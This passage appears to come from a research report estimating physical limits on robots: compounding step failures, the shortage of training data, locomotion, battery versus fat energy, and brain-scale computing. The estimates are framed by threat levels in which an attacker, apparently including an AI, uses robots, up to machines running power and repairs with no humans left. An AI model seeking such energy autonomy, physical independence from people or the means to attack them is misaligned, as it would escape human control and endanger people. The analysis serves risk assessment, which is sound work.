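With p = 0.99 and n = 100, this gives 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so a robot that gets 99 per cent of its steps right would finish a 100-step repair only 37 per cent of the time. To finish nine repairs in ten, it would need to get about 99.9 per cent of its steps right. A success rate per step can therefore sound much better than the rate for the whole task. For example, a robot that cleared a room of 14 toys 56 per cent of the time would be handling each toy correctly about 96 per cent of the time.

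*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that its system averaged 0.70 on the BEHAVIOR task of tidying a bathroom but finished the whole job in only two of ten attempts. It also averaged 0.70 for spraying fruit trees, and finished that job in seven of ten. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) observes that most robot demonstrations last a few minutes at most. Rebuilding a car engine, by comparison, takes a person hours.

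The formula underestimates how often a robot succeeds if it can retry failed steps. Suppose the robot notices every failed step and gets one more try, which also works 99 per cent of the time. Then one step in 10,000 fails for good, and the robot finishes the 100-step repair 99 per cent of the time. Figure's robot did something like this when it missed a toy and reached for it again from another angle. Retrying does not help if the first try broke the part, and it is likely to fail too if the gripper cannot hold the bolt.

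Robots must be far more reliable to work unattended. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that one of Physical Intelligence's models packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. At that pace a robot would pack 3,960 items in 24 hours, and with a success rate of 99 per cent it would fail about 40 times. To have an even chance of a day without a failure, it would have to fail no more than about once in 5,700 items, a success rate of 99.98 per cent. For nine days in ten to pass without a failure, the limit would be about one in 37,600.

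Robots are commercially useful at much lower success rates because people are there to help. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025), he says the machines drop a package a few times an hour, and human operators then step in. The machines had sorted more than 100 million packages in 22 robot-years, or about 520 an hour, so three drops an hour would mean a success rate of roughly 99.4 per cent. One of Physical Intelligence's customers also has a team that intervenes remotely.

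Short tests cannot establish this kind of reliability. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that a robot that succeeds in 90 per cent of 70 attempts could have a true success rate between about 80 and 96 per cent. Even 1,800 block stackings without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 600, and only for that task.

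How much these success rates matter depends on the level of threat. An attacker at level 1 doesn't need a reliable robot. If the attacker sends three robots, each with a 37 per cent chance of success, at least one will succeed about three times in four, provided that they don't all fail for the same reason. At level 3, people can deal with the robots' failures, as they do in Ambi's warehouses.

At level 4 other robots would have to do the clearing up, but they would not need to be perfect. If every failed repair left the original fault in place and broke one more thing, robots that succeeded 37 per cent of the time would turn 100 repair jobs into 126, and the backlog would grow until everything stopped. Robots that succeeded 90 per cent of the time would turn 100 jobs into 20. The break-even point in this example is a success rate of 50 per cent, and it rises if each failure does more damage,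 as a short circuit in a power station might.

### The shortage of robot data

Goldberg puts the gap between the data available for language models and for robots at 100,000 years, based on the time a person would need to read or view all the text and images that went into a large model. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for text alone. Reading 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, at 240 words a minute without a break would take around 90,000 years. The largest set of robot recordings he knew of in 2025 totaled about one year. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

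He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots and questions only when, but he doesn't mean this comparison as a forecast. It counts all hours as equally useful, and nobody knows how many hours a robot needs, though one that repairs pumps probably needs less data than the equivalent of the entire internet.

Goldberg sees problems with getting this data from simulation or online video instead. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but handling depends on tiny details of friction and shape, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but he does not expect anyone to extract precise finger movements from it in the foreseeable future. He would rather use conventional engineering to make robots reliable at narrow jobs, and have them record data as they work. Ambi's robots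 gathered their 22 years of data in four years. He has a stake in that approach, although it has clearly worked for sorting parcels.

Figure is nonetheless relying on video. Its collection of human behaviour, called Index, was growing by about 35 minutes of video every second, according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. At that rate, it would gain 2,100 years of video per year and 100,000 years in less than half a century. In the 30 homes, the full model succeeded 56 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent for a copy that had learned the three chores but had not trained on Index. Figure also says that performance rises predictably as human data grows. Generalist AI had earlier claimed the same for robot data, and says in *GEN-1*, the company's own account of its model, that every task it was tracking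 improved together.

LiberAI's results suggest that the type of data matters more than the amount. In its comparison, a robot learned more from 10,000 hours of sensor-glove recordings than from 2 million hours of web video. This supports Brooks's doubts about video, although the gloves' advantage was that they measured movement, and he is mainly concerned with touch. It also makes the 100,000-year gap look less daunting, because in that experiment one hour of glove recordings was more useful than 200 hours of video.

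These are all companies' claims about their own products, and they only partly answer Goldberg. Getting from 56 to 99 per cent means cutting failures from 44 in every 100 attempts to one, and an upward curve that stops at 56 per cent gives little idea of how much data that would take. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to other firms, which upload recordings of their own tasks to adapt them (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, Physical Intelligence, 2026). Its best models evidently still gain from fresh data for each new job.

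General-purpose language models may overcome part of the shortage. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in July that its Claude models had improved at robotics without any concerted effort, through "much more general scaling". *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a firm that evaluates robot models, reports that by November language models held the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every model designed for robots. Playground compares each model with π0, which Physical Intelligence released in October 2024. The leading model's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. The newest language models do better than their coding skills would predict, so Playground suspects that the laboratories have begun to train them specifically for robots, but it cannot confirm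 this from public results.

Language models are still poor at grasping. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November test in which nine models controlling a simulated humanoid failed to get any laundry into a washing machine and put only five dishes in a rack in 90 attempts. Whenever they moved a box, they pressed it between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. They are also slow because GPT-6 Astra has to stop for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. Some of that delay is easy to remove. In a separate experiment, Astra controlled real robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. Better control software, with no change to the model, cut the typical time from 16.6 minutes to 4 and raised its success from five attempts in ten to all ten.

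According to Playground, the best language model completed about one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a test on real robots, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115 worth of computing. If the pace of improvement since September lasts another year, Playground projects that the success rate will reach nine in ten, at about 3 minutes and $12 per success. At the slower pace of the previous two years, the rate would reach about a quarter. Most of the recent improvement comes from two models released eight days apart, which is weak evidence of a trend. Even a success rate of nine in ten would be far too low for unattended packing, which requires no more than one failure in thousands of attempts, though it would be well above the break-even point for robots that repair one another's mistakes.

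## Movement and energy supply compared with animals

A robot sent to repair a power line has to reach it with enough energy left to do the job. Animals cross rough terrain every day without roads or charging points. Robots can now outsprint people on a flat track, but they cope badly with obstacles, and a typical humanoid has to recharge after a few hours.

### Range, agility and robustness

Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024), in *Why animals can outrun robots*, reviewed what biologists and engineers know about running, a term they also apply to walking and jumping. They compared animals with robots on range, agility and robustness, and animals did better on all three. Range is how far a runner can go on its own. Agility covers speed, jumping, turning and recovery from a shove. Robustness is how well a runner keeps its range and agility when something changes, such as the ground, its load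 or the number of working legs. The reviewers compared representative animals and machines because they saw no principled way to average over such different runners.

Range depends on how much energy a runner stores and on its cost of transport:

cost of transport = energy used ÷ (weight × distance)

The longest walk on a single battery charge that the reviewers knew of was 65 kilometres in 31 hours, by Cornell University's robot Ranger. Burden's *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots* (2024) gives its mass as 9.9 kilograms, including about 2.3 kilograms of battery. At 0.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per kilogram, the battery would hold 0.46 kWh, or 1.66 million joules. Ranger weighs 97 newtons, so its cost of transport was roughly 1.66 million ÷ (97 × 65,000) ≈ 0.26, and its average power was about 15 watts. The reviewers put its cost of transport at half that of human walking.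 But Ranger moved at about 2 kilometres an hour on a smooth track, and a small rock could have tripped it. Exceptional human athletes run hundreds of kilometres over several days on rough ground, eating as they go.

When the review came out, robots were also less agile than animals of similar size. The animals ran faster, jumped higher and turned more sharply, and the difference was greater on uneven or soft ground.

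Robustness is the hardest of the three to quantify, so the reviewers rely on examples. A horse grows to 20 times its birth weight and can run throughout. A rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its own weight without tiring. Many lizards and insects shed a limb to distract a predator and escape on the remaining ones. A robot's range and agility drop steeply when it carries a heavy load or has a damaged leg.

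### Good parts that work badly together

One possible explanation is that animals have better parts. To test this, the reviewers divided each runner into five subsystems: power, frame, actuation, sensing and control. The figures below come mostly from Burden.

| Subsystem | Measure | Animals | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Usable energy stored per kilogram | 6.7 kWh (fat) | 2.7 kWh (petrol), 0.2 kWh (battery) |
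| Power | Power delivered per kilogram | 1.2 kW | 10.9 kW (battery), 0.2 kW (petrol engine) |
| Frame | Strength for a given density, with bone as 1 | 1 | 6 (carbon fibre), 2 (steel), 1.3 (aluminium) |
| Actuation | Peak torque (turning force) per kilogram | 6 to 133 newton-metres | 14 to 164 newton-metres (electric motor) |
| Actuation | Power per kilogram | 50 to 350 watts | 1,000 to 10,000 watts (electric motor) |
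| Sensing | Light sensors | About 100 million | About 100 million |
| Sensing | Touch and strain sensors | Hundreds in some insects, about 250,000 in people | About ten |
| Control | Signal delay, with a network cable as 1 | About 900 | 1 |
| Control | Neurons | 1 million to 86 billion | 10,000 to 1 million |

Animals have a clear lead in only three rows: stored energy, touch and strain sensors, and the number of neurons. The neuron comparison covers only chips that imitate the electrical spikes of nerve cells. Muscle produces two to five times as much torque per kilogram as a motor that drives a joint directly. The motor needs gears to match muscle, and gears add weight and waste some energy. But motors can turn more than 90 per cent of the energy they receive into movement, compared with about 30 per cent for muscle in most animals.

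Burden and colleagues then imagine a cyborg made from the best biological and artificial parts. It burns fat for energy, moves its carbon-fibre bones with muscles, has sensors all over its body, and sends signals through fast cables to an enormous neural network. They suspect that engineers could not make even a simulation of this creature as agile or robust as a real animal. If they are right, the main problem must be how engineers combine the parts rather than the parts themselves.

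The reviewers name four obstacles to doing that well. Engineers have few agreed ways of measuring agility and robustness, so it is hard to tell whether a change has improved a design. Improving one part can also make things harder for another, as when a bigger battery adds range but gives the legs more weight to carry. Combined parts can behave in ways that none of them does alone, which the reviewers call emergence, and engineers discover this only when they build the combination. The fourth obstacle is the number of possible combinations. A robot with 20 design choices and ten options for each could take 10²⁰ forms. A computer testing a million forms per second would need about 3 million years to test them all.

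Kaushik Jayaram, one of the reviewers, has faced such trade-offs in his own work. He and colleagues at Harvard built HAMR-Jr, a cockroach-inspired robot small enough to fit on a penny. According to CU Boulder's *Robots can’t outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why*, it sprints forwards and backwards very fast but moves less well sideways or over bumps. A cockroach, by contrast, can run across gravel, climb walls and squeeze through cracks.

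Combining parts can also give a robot useful properties that no single part has. For example, engineers sometimes put a spring between a motor and the joint it drives. The motor can still deliver a lot of torque, but the joint gives when something pushes back, which makes the leg easier to control. The reviewers suggest first designing small units that each have their own piece of frame, motor, sensor and controller, then assembling them into a whole robot. Jayaram's later robot CLARI has legs that each work as a small robot.

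The cyborg is a thought experiment, and the reviewers only suspect how it would turn out. Their argument by elimination also depends on having compared the right parts, and the table omits some things that animals do well, such as healing. They still expect robots to overtake animals eventually, because engineers can copy an improvement from one machine to another, whereas an improvement in one animal species doesn't pass to others.

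### Faster than people, on a track

Robots overtook people on flat ground in 2026. In 2022 the fastest two-legged robot took 24.73 seconds to run 100 metres. Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, won the 100 metres at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025 in 21.50 seconds. At the second Games a year later, it ran 9.39 seconds on the opening day and 8.64 in the final, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?*, compared with Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. Tiangong Ultra also ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, almost five seconds faster than the human record, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026).

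Robots have improved similarly in longer races. Tiangong Ultra won the first Beijing half-marathon for humanoids in April 2025 in 2 hours 40 minutes, with several battery changes. In April 2026 a robot from the phone maker Honor, steering itself, won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, nearly seven minutes faster than the human record. Another Honor robot, controlled remotely by a person, finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but the rules multiplied its time by 1.2, to almost 58 minutes, so it did not win. About 40 per cent of the entrants steered themselves, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026).

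These results overturn less of the 2024 review than the headlines suggest, because people are slow runners for their size. A cheetah at Cincinnati Zoo, lighter than the 75-kilogram Tiangong Ultra, ran 100 metres in 5.95 seconds in 2012. Four-legged robots have not closed the gap with animals either. White Rhino, a quadruped from Zhejiang University, set a Guinness record of 16.33 seconds in May 2025, and the best humanoid has since run the distance in just over half that time.

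The races also unintentionally tested the robots' robustness. Tiangong Ultra cannot stop quickly from its top speed of more than 17 metres per second, so the organisers put a crash mat beyond the finish line. After its 8.86-second run, the robot hit the mat and fell over, and its torso caught fire. In the other semi-final, a robot broke apart on the track, according to The Business Times' *Chinese robots have beaten Usain Bolt’s 100 m record*. The half-marathon winner ran into a railing near the end and needed people to help it up, according to Macao News' *Shenzhen’s Honor robot smashes the human world record at the Beijing half-marathon*. Another entrant fell near the start and carried on with packing tape round its upper body.

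Alan Fern of Oregon State University, whose team set the 2022 record, calls the progress since then an "enormous achievement". He attributes recent gains mostly to better hardware and more refined control, and not to any great technical breakthrough. This fits the reviewers' view that engineers could get much more out of existing kinds of parts, but it doesn't prove it, because the motors and cooling systems also improved.

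A robot's sprint speed is also a poor guide to how well it can do useful work. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that the harder questions are whether a robot can stop safely, notice an unexpected obstacle, recover from a mistake and carry on (ABC News, *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record*, 2026). Jack Guo, who leads the development of Tiangong Ultra, takes a similar view, and his immediate aim is to make the body and its movement control reliable enough for everyday use (NDTV, *After Outrunning Usain Bolt, China's Robot Champion Races Towards Real-World Work*). Omni, a smaller model from his team, has climbed the stairs from the first floor of the company's headquarters to the 17th. Another of the company's robots has lifted boxes of 8 to 12 kilograms onto shelves at an engine factory in Beijing, which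 calls the work an early-stage exploration.

How much these limits constrain an AI depends on where its machines need to go. Someone who wants to attack a person quickly can already use an armed drone, which doesn't need legs. Machines that kept an industrial society going could travel mostly on wheels, as human repair crews do. Legs matter for the last stretch, such as up ladders, across rubble or through the mud under a pylon. A robot that falls there needs to get up without help.

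### The energy in a fall

A falling humanoid robot can injure bystanders as well as damage itself. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size humanoid while it is walking. Tendons in human legs store energy in one step and return it in the next. Most current humanoids are stiff and keep their balance with powerful motors, which pump energy into the legs whenever the robot starts to tip. The legs get rid of that energy by pushing against the ground within a few hundred milliseconds, but if the correction fails, the robot falls with its metal limbs swinging. When a reader suggested cutting power to the motors during a fall, Brooks replied that the limbs would already be moving fast.

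Small humanoids seem safe enough, but Brooks warns against assuming that larger ones will be. Doubling a robot's size in every direction multiplies its mass by 2³ = 8, and he concludes that its motors then have to put in eight times as much energy.

That is correct for limbs that swing at the same speed as before, since kinetic energy at a given speed is proportional to mass. It leaves out the height of the fall. A toppling robot gains energy equal to its mass times gravity times the distance its centre of mass drops, and doubling the robot's height doubles that distance too:

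2³ × 2 = 2⁴ = 16

If a robot 90 centimetres tall weighs 10 kilograms and its centre of mass drops 45 centimetres in a fall, it lands with about 44 joules of energy. A scaled-up copy 1.8 metres tall would weigh 80 kilograms, drop 90 centimetres and land with about 706 joules, 16 times as much. The energy of the limbs also rises 16-fold under Brooks's assumption that they accelerate equally hard, if they swing through twice the distance, because energy is force times distance and moving eight times the mass takes eight times the force.

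Real robots don't follow this rule exactly. A designer can save weight on a large robot with thinner shells or carbon fibre. But Brooks points out that a leg's strength grows only with its cross-section, so a robot twice as tall may need proportionally thicker, heavier legs.

Tiangong Ultra sprinting at 17 metres per second has ½ × 75 × 17² ≈ 10,800 joules of kinetic energy, far more than 706 joules and about as much as a small car at 15 kilometres an hour. It could injure or kill somebody by running into them.

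### Batteries and body fat

A sprint lasts seconds, whereas a repair job can take all day. Burden and colleagues write that fat gives an animal about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as a battery gives a robot. The supplementary figures point to a smaller gap. Pure fat contains 39.5 megajoules per kilogram, fat tissue is 87 per cent fat, and cells turn about 70 per cent of the energy into ATP, the molecule that powers muscles:

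39.5 × 0.87 × 0.70 ≈ 24 megajoules ≈ 6.7 kWh per kilogram

The batteries of the four robots that Burden lists store an average of 0.19 kWh per kilogram, and the best store 0.217. Fat stores 31 to 35 times as much. Motors make up much of this difference because they are more efficient than muscle. If muscle turns 30 per cent of its energy into movement and a motor turns 90 per cent, a kilogram of fat yields about 2 kWh of mechanical work and a kilogram of battery about 0.17. Fat then yields 12 times as much work per kilogram, or slightly more after losses in the robot's gears.

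An actual humanoid has a further handicap, which is that it carries little battery. Figure says that its Figure 03 has a 2.3 kWh battery and runs for about five hours. Its average power is therefore:

2.3 kWh ÷ 5 hours = 0.46 kW, or 460 watts

For the person, take Burden's representative human, who weighs 100 kilograms and carries 18 kilograms of fat. Physiologists measure a person's power consumption in food energy, before any losses, so the 70 per cent drops out of the sum:

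18 × 39.5 × 0.87 ≈ 619 megajoules ≈ 172 kWh

A fairly active person uses an average of about 150 watts over day and night, or 3,100 kilocalories a day. At that rate, the fat would last 172 kWh ÷ 0.15 kW ≈ 1,150 hours, or 48 days. This is 230 times as long as the robot's five hours, because the person starts with 75 times as much energy and uses it a third as fast. To run for 48 days, the robot would need about 530 kWh, stored in batteries weighing nearly three tonnes.

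Nobody could work for 48 days without food, because a starving person loses muscle along with fat and becomes weak long before the fat runs out. But 48 days is still the right order of magnitude. The ten prisoners who died in the Irish hunger strike of 1981 took water and salt, and survived for between 46 and 73 days.

The comparison also makes the robot look slightly worse than it should, because the person's 150 watts includes sleep. During hard physical work a person may use 300 watts or more, which is not so far below the robot's 460. The robot can also switch itself off. A charged lithium battery loses only a small part of its energy in a month, while a 100-kilogram person uses nearly 90 watts just lying still, so robots that only had to wait for a signal could easily outlast people.

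Machines also refuel faster than animals. Burden assumes that a robot's battery charges in an hour, while a person needs months to put on 18 kilograms of fat. (The supplement gives digestion a higher rate than battery charging, 0.8 kilowatts per kilogram of gut compared with 0.2 per kilogram of battery, but its own inputs for a human give only about 0.08 for digestion.) Filling a petrol tank is many thousands of times faster than either charging or digestion. A petrol pump delivers as much energy in a fraction of a second as a person eats in a day.

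A running time of five hours is plenty for most attacks. It becomes a serious problem only at level 4, where nobody is left to run the grid and machines need energy autonomy, the ability to obtain energy without human help.

### Sockets and spare batteries

The simplest approach is for the robot to plug itself in. Robot vacuum cleaners have driven back to their docks for years, and Figure 03 can charge at 2 kilowatts through coils in its feet while standing on a pad. A full charge would take about 70 minutes, so the robot could work for around 80 per cent of the day, but it has to stay near a charger. At a walking pace of 4 kilometres an hour, it would have to turn back after 10 kilometres, and much sooner if it had a job to do on arrival.

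Robots can avoid waiting to recharge by swapping batteries. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed its Walker S2 humanoid replacing its own spent battery in about three minutes. Spare batteries could also let a robot work far from any socket. A battery with the capacity of Figure 03's would weigh about 12 kilograms at the energy density of the batteries in the review's robots, so a van carrying a tonne of them could keep one robot working for about 17 days, though the van would need a human or machine driver.

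Both methods use mains electricity, which comes from a grid that people maintain. In a long blackout, robots sent to restore power could not recharge from the grid. Backup generators and stored batteries would keep them running for a while, as they do for hospitals.

Batteries also wear out. If a battery lasts for 1,000 full charges, a reasonable figure for many lithium-ion cells, a robot working round the clock would use it up in eight or nine months. A fleet of robots that could change their own batteries would still need a factory to make new ones.

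### Petrol, flies and firewood

Combustion fuel stores much more energy than a battery of the same weight. BigDog, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, carried 4.73 kilograms of petrol with a chemical energy of 61.5 kWh. Its small engine converted about a quarter of this into mechanical energy. Including the weight of the tank, the fuel supplied 2.7 kWh of mechanical energy per kilogram, 14 times as much as a battery. But the engine was heavy, and at its full 15 horsepower it would have emptied the tank in around 80 minutes. It was also loud. The US Marine Corps decided against a larger successor in 2015, partly because the noise would have given away the soldiers' position.

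A petrol-powered robot can go where there are no sockets, but it depends on oil wells, refineries and tankers instead of a grid. It could run on abandoned fuel for a while, but petrol typically deteriorates in storage within months to a year or two.

Some researchers have tried to build robots that eat. The best-known are the EcoBots, from a group in Bristol, England. Each contains microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food and release electrons to an electrode. The current slowly charges a capacitor, and when the capacitor is full, the robot makes a small movement, then waits for it to recharge. EcoBot-II ran for 12 days on eight dead flies, moving a few centimetres at a time. EcoBot-III, from 2010, took in its own food and water, got rid of the waste and kept going for a week. Another Bristol robot, Row-bot, paddles across dirty water and takes it in as fuel. In tests, its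 fuel cell produced more energy than the robot needed to row to its next feeding spot.

These robots come closest to living as animals do, but they produce very little power. Eight houseflies contain perhaps 600 joules of chemical energy. Spread over 12 days, that is about 0.0006 watts, even if the bacteria had wasted none of it. Figure 03 uses more than 700,000 times as much power. Larger fuel cells would produce more, but a humanoid would have to carry a great many of them.

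Burning plants is more promising. In 2009 an American company, funded by the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a military vehicle that would gather twigs and leaves and burn them to drive a steam engine. No such vehicle entered service. Wood can clearly power vehicles, since hundreds of thousands in Europe ran on gas made from it during the Second World War. Dry wood holds about 4.5 kWh per kilogram. If a small engine and generator turned a tenth of that into electricity, a robot using 460 watts around the clock would need about 25 kilograms of wood a day. It would have to find the wood, cut it, dry it and clear out the ash, all with the hands and success rates of current robots. This work would take up much of its day, as finding food and eating do for many animals.

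### Living on sunlight

Solar-powered machines need no fuel deliveries. NASA's Opportunity rover drove 45 kilometres on Mars over 14 years with nobody there to refuel or repair it. Engineers on Earth planned its route, and wind occasionally blew dust off its panels, until a planet-wide storm blocked the sunlight in 2018. Ranger covered more ground in 31 hours, which suggests that a machine can do little on the power from panels it carries.

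A humanoid would have the same difficulty. A good one-square-metre solar panel produces about 1.1 kWh a day in a place that gets the equivalent of five hours of full sun. That would run Figure 03 for less than two and a half hours. A panel that size is awkward to wear, and it would spend much of the time in shade or indoors.

Solar power is much more practical if the panels stay on the ground and the robots come to them to recharge. To work around the clock, one robot would need 11 kWh a day, or about 10 square metres of panel, plus batteries for the night and extra capacity for losses and cloudy weeks. A million robots would need about 10 square kilometres of panel, less than the area of many existing solar farms. A shortage of sunlight or land would not stop machines from powering themselves, and neither would the low energy density of batteries if the machines worked near their chargers.

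Robots that ran on solar power would have to maintain a small electricity grid. Solar panels commonly last 25 years or more, but the inverters that convert their current often fail after 10 to 15, and the batteries wear out sooner. Robots could probably learn to replace an inverter long before they could make one, so the grid would keep running as long as the supply of human-made spares lasted.

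## Robot computing and cognition compared with animals

A robot's battery has to run its computer as well as its motors, which limits how powerful a computer it can carry. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Engineers commonly rate computers for neural networks in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations they do per second. Brains don't do arithmetic in this sense, so researchers ask how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do a brain's work.

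### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his answer on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. He explains the method in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998). About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes:

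1 million detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴.

This assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. Scaling by the number of cells instead gives a much lower total of about 10¹², because the retina has roughly 100 million nerve cells, including light receptors, and the brain has about 86 billion. Moravec checked his figure against chess. By his measure, machines reached world-champion level with about a thirtieth of a human brain's computing power, and he found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain to chess. This is weak support because nobody has measured how much of his brain Kasparov used. Better programs have since beaten grandmasters on ordinary phones.

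Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his four methods is to count the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries a signal on average once every one to ten seconds, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) to reproduce the effect of each signal, it would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to match the brain.

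The top of this range is 10,000 times the bottom. Uncertainty about the number of synapses accounts for a factor of ten, and uncertainty about how often neurons fire accounts for another ten. The remaining factor of 100 comes from not knowing how much of a synapse's chemistry matters to what the brain can do. Another of Carlsmith's methods uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain, running on 20 watts, can erase fewer than 10²² bits a second. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance.

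### Robot computers on Moravec's ladder

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec applied his measure to other animals. The table compares his estimates with two Nvidia products: Jetson Thor, a computer for humanoid robots on sale since 2025, and the B200, a data-centre chip introduced in 2024. Nvidia advertises Thor at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, but that figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The table excludes these skipped operations.

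| Brain or computer | Operations per second | Precision | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | 10⁷ | – | – |
| Guppy | 10⁹ | – | – |
| Lizard | 5 × 10⁹ | – | – |
| Mouse | 10¹¹ | – | – |
| Monkey | 5 × 10¹² | – | – |
| Human, Moravec's estimate | 10¹⁴ | – | 20 watts |
| Human, Carlsmith's range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | – | 20 watts |
| Jetson Thor | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 8 bits | 40 to 130 watts |
| Jetson Thor | 10¹⁵ | 4 bits | 40 to 130 watts |
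| B200 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 8 bits | 1,000 watts |
| B200 | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 4 bits | 1,000 watts |

Precision is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. With 8 bits a number can take 256 values, and with 4 bits only 16. Neural networks often work well at such low precision, which lets a chip do more operations per second.

Thor's rated speed is five to ten times Moravec's estimate for the human brain. The B200 is faster still, but it alone would drain the 2.3 kWh battery of a Figure 03 humanoid in 2.3 hours. Thor at full power would use more than a quarter of the 460 watts that robot draws on average.

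These are peak speeds, and a robot may get only a small fraction of them. Suppose Thor runs a language model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. At 4 bits each, they take up 3.5 gigabytes. To write one token, the chip has to read all of them from memory, which supplies 273 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most 78 tokens a second. Each token takes about 14 billion operations:

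78 × 14 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² operations per second

That is about a thousandth of the chip's 4-bit peak, and falls between the mouse and the monkey on Moravec's ladder. Thor computes much faster when it can use each parameter many times per read from memory, as it can with the patches of a camera image. A brain avoids much of this moving of data between memory and processor because its synapses both store what it has learned and take part in the computing.

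Fast hardware is also useless without a program that can do the job. Moravec predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that brain-level hardware would reach cheap machines in the 2020s, and by his own measure it has. But in 2000 he also expected that by about 2010 robots with 5,000 million instructions per second, the lizard's level, could be programmed for almost any simple chore. Desktop computers passed that speed several years early, but no such robots appeared. In a discussion hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Moravec had written that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as fast hardware.

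### On board or over a network

A robot can use a computer too large for it to carry by sending its sensor data to that computer. Two early mobile robots in California, the Stanford Cart and Shakey, took their commands by radio from mainframe computers. In 1980, with a better program and a faster computer, the Cart still needed five hours to get through 30 metres of obstacles.

Large models often have to run outside the robot because they don't fit in the memory of its onboard computer. The Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2 models have about a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, while Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, has 128 gigabytes of memory.

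The drawback of a remote computer is delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 milliseconds for the round trip. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to stay upright, or one every 12 milliseconds, according to *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic. The signal alone would take up most of that time. Today's language models need 2.5 to 5 seconds to compute each command without extended reasoning, which is 200 to 400 times too slow, and typically 15 to 60 seconds with it.

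Bandwidth is another constraint. One low-resolution colour camera (640 by 480 pixels, 30 frames a second) produces 221 megabits a second before compression. Compression reduces this to a few megabits a second but takes time and loses detail. The commands sent back to the robot need far less bandwidth.

Robots can also lose the signal altogether, in a basement or tunnel, or because somebody jams it. A walking robot with no onboard controller would then soon fall over. If a fleet depends on one data centre, a failure there can stop every robot at once.

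Many companies therefore give a robot two programs that run at different speeds. A slow planner, often a language model, decides what to do next, and a fast controller turns its decision into movements. An octopus's brain and arms divide the work in a similar way. In the February 2025 version of Figure's Helix system, a planner with 7 billion parameters updated its instructions seven to nine times a second, and a much smaller network controlled the upper body 200 times a second. Both ran on board the robot. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a small planner reduces delay, and infers that folding clothes or unloading a dishwasher does not yet require a more intelligent one.

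Only the fast program, the controller, has to run on the robot. A planner in a distant data centre could send the robot an instruction to replace a fuse, and losing contact for a minute would do no harm if the controller could finish the job or stop safely.

A slow language model can also write a fast controller. Berman and colleagues had models write control programs in Python, and programs by three Claude models kept a simulated robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds. The researchers paused the simulator whenever a model needed time to compute, but once a program is finished, the model's slowness no longer matters.

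### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Moravec explains it by evolution. Animals have been seeing, moving and finding their way for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them very good at it. Written arithmetic is recent, and people do it badly. Moravec calculates that a human brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would be a million times faster than the early computers.

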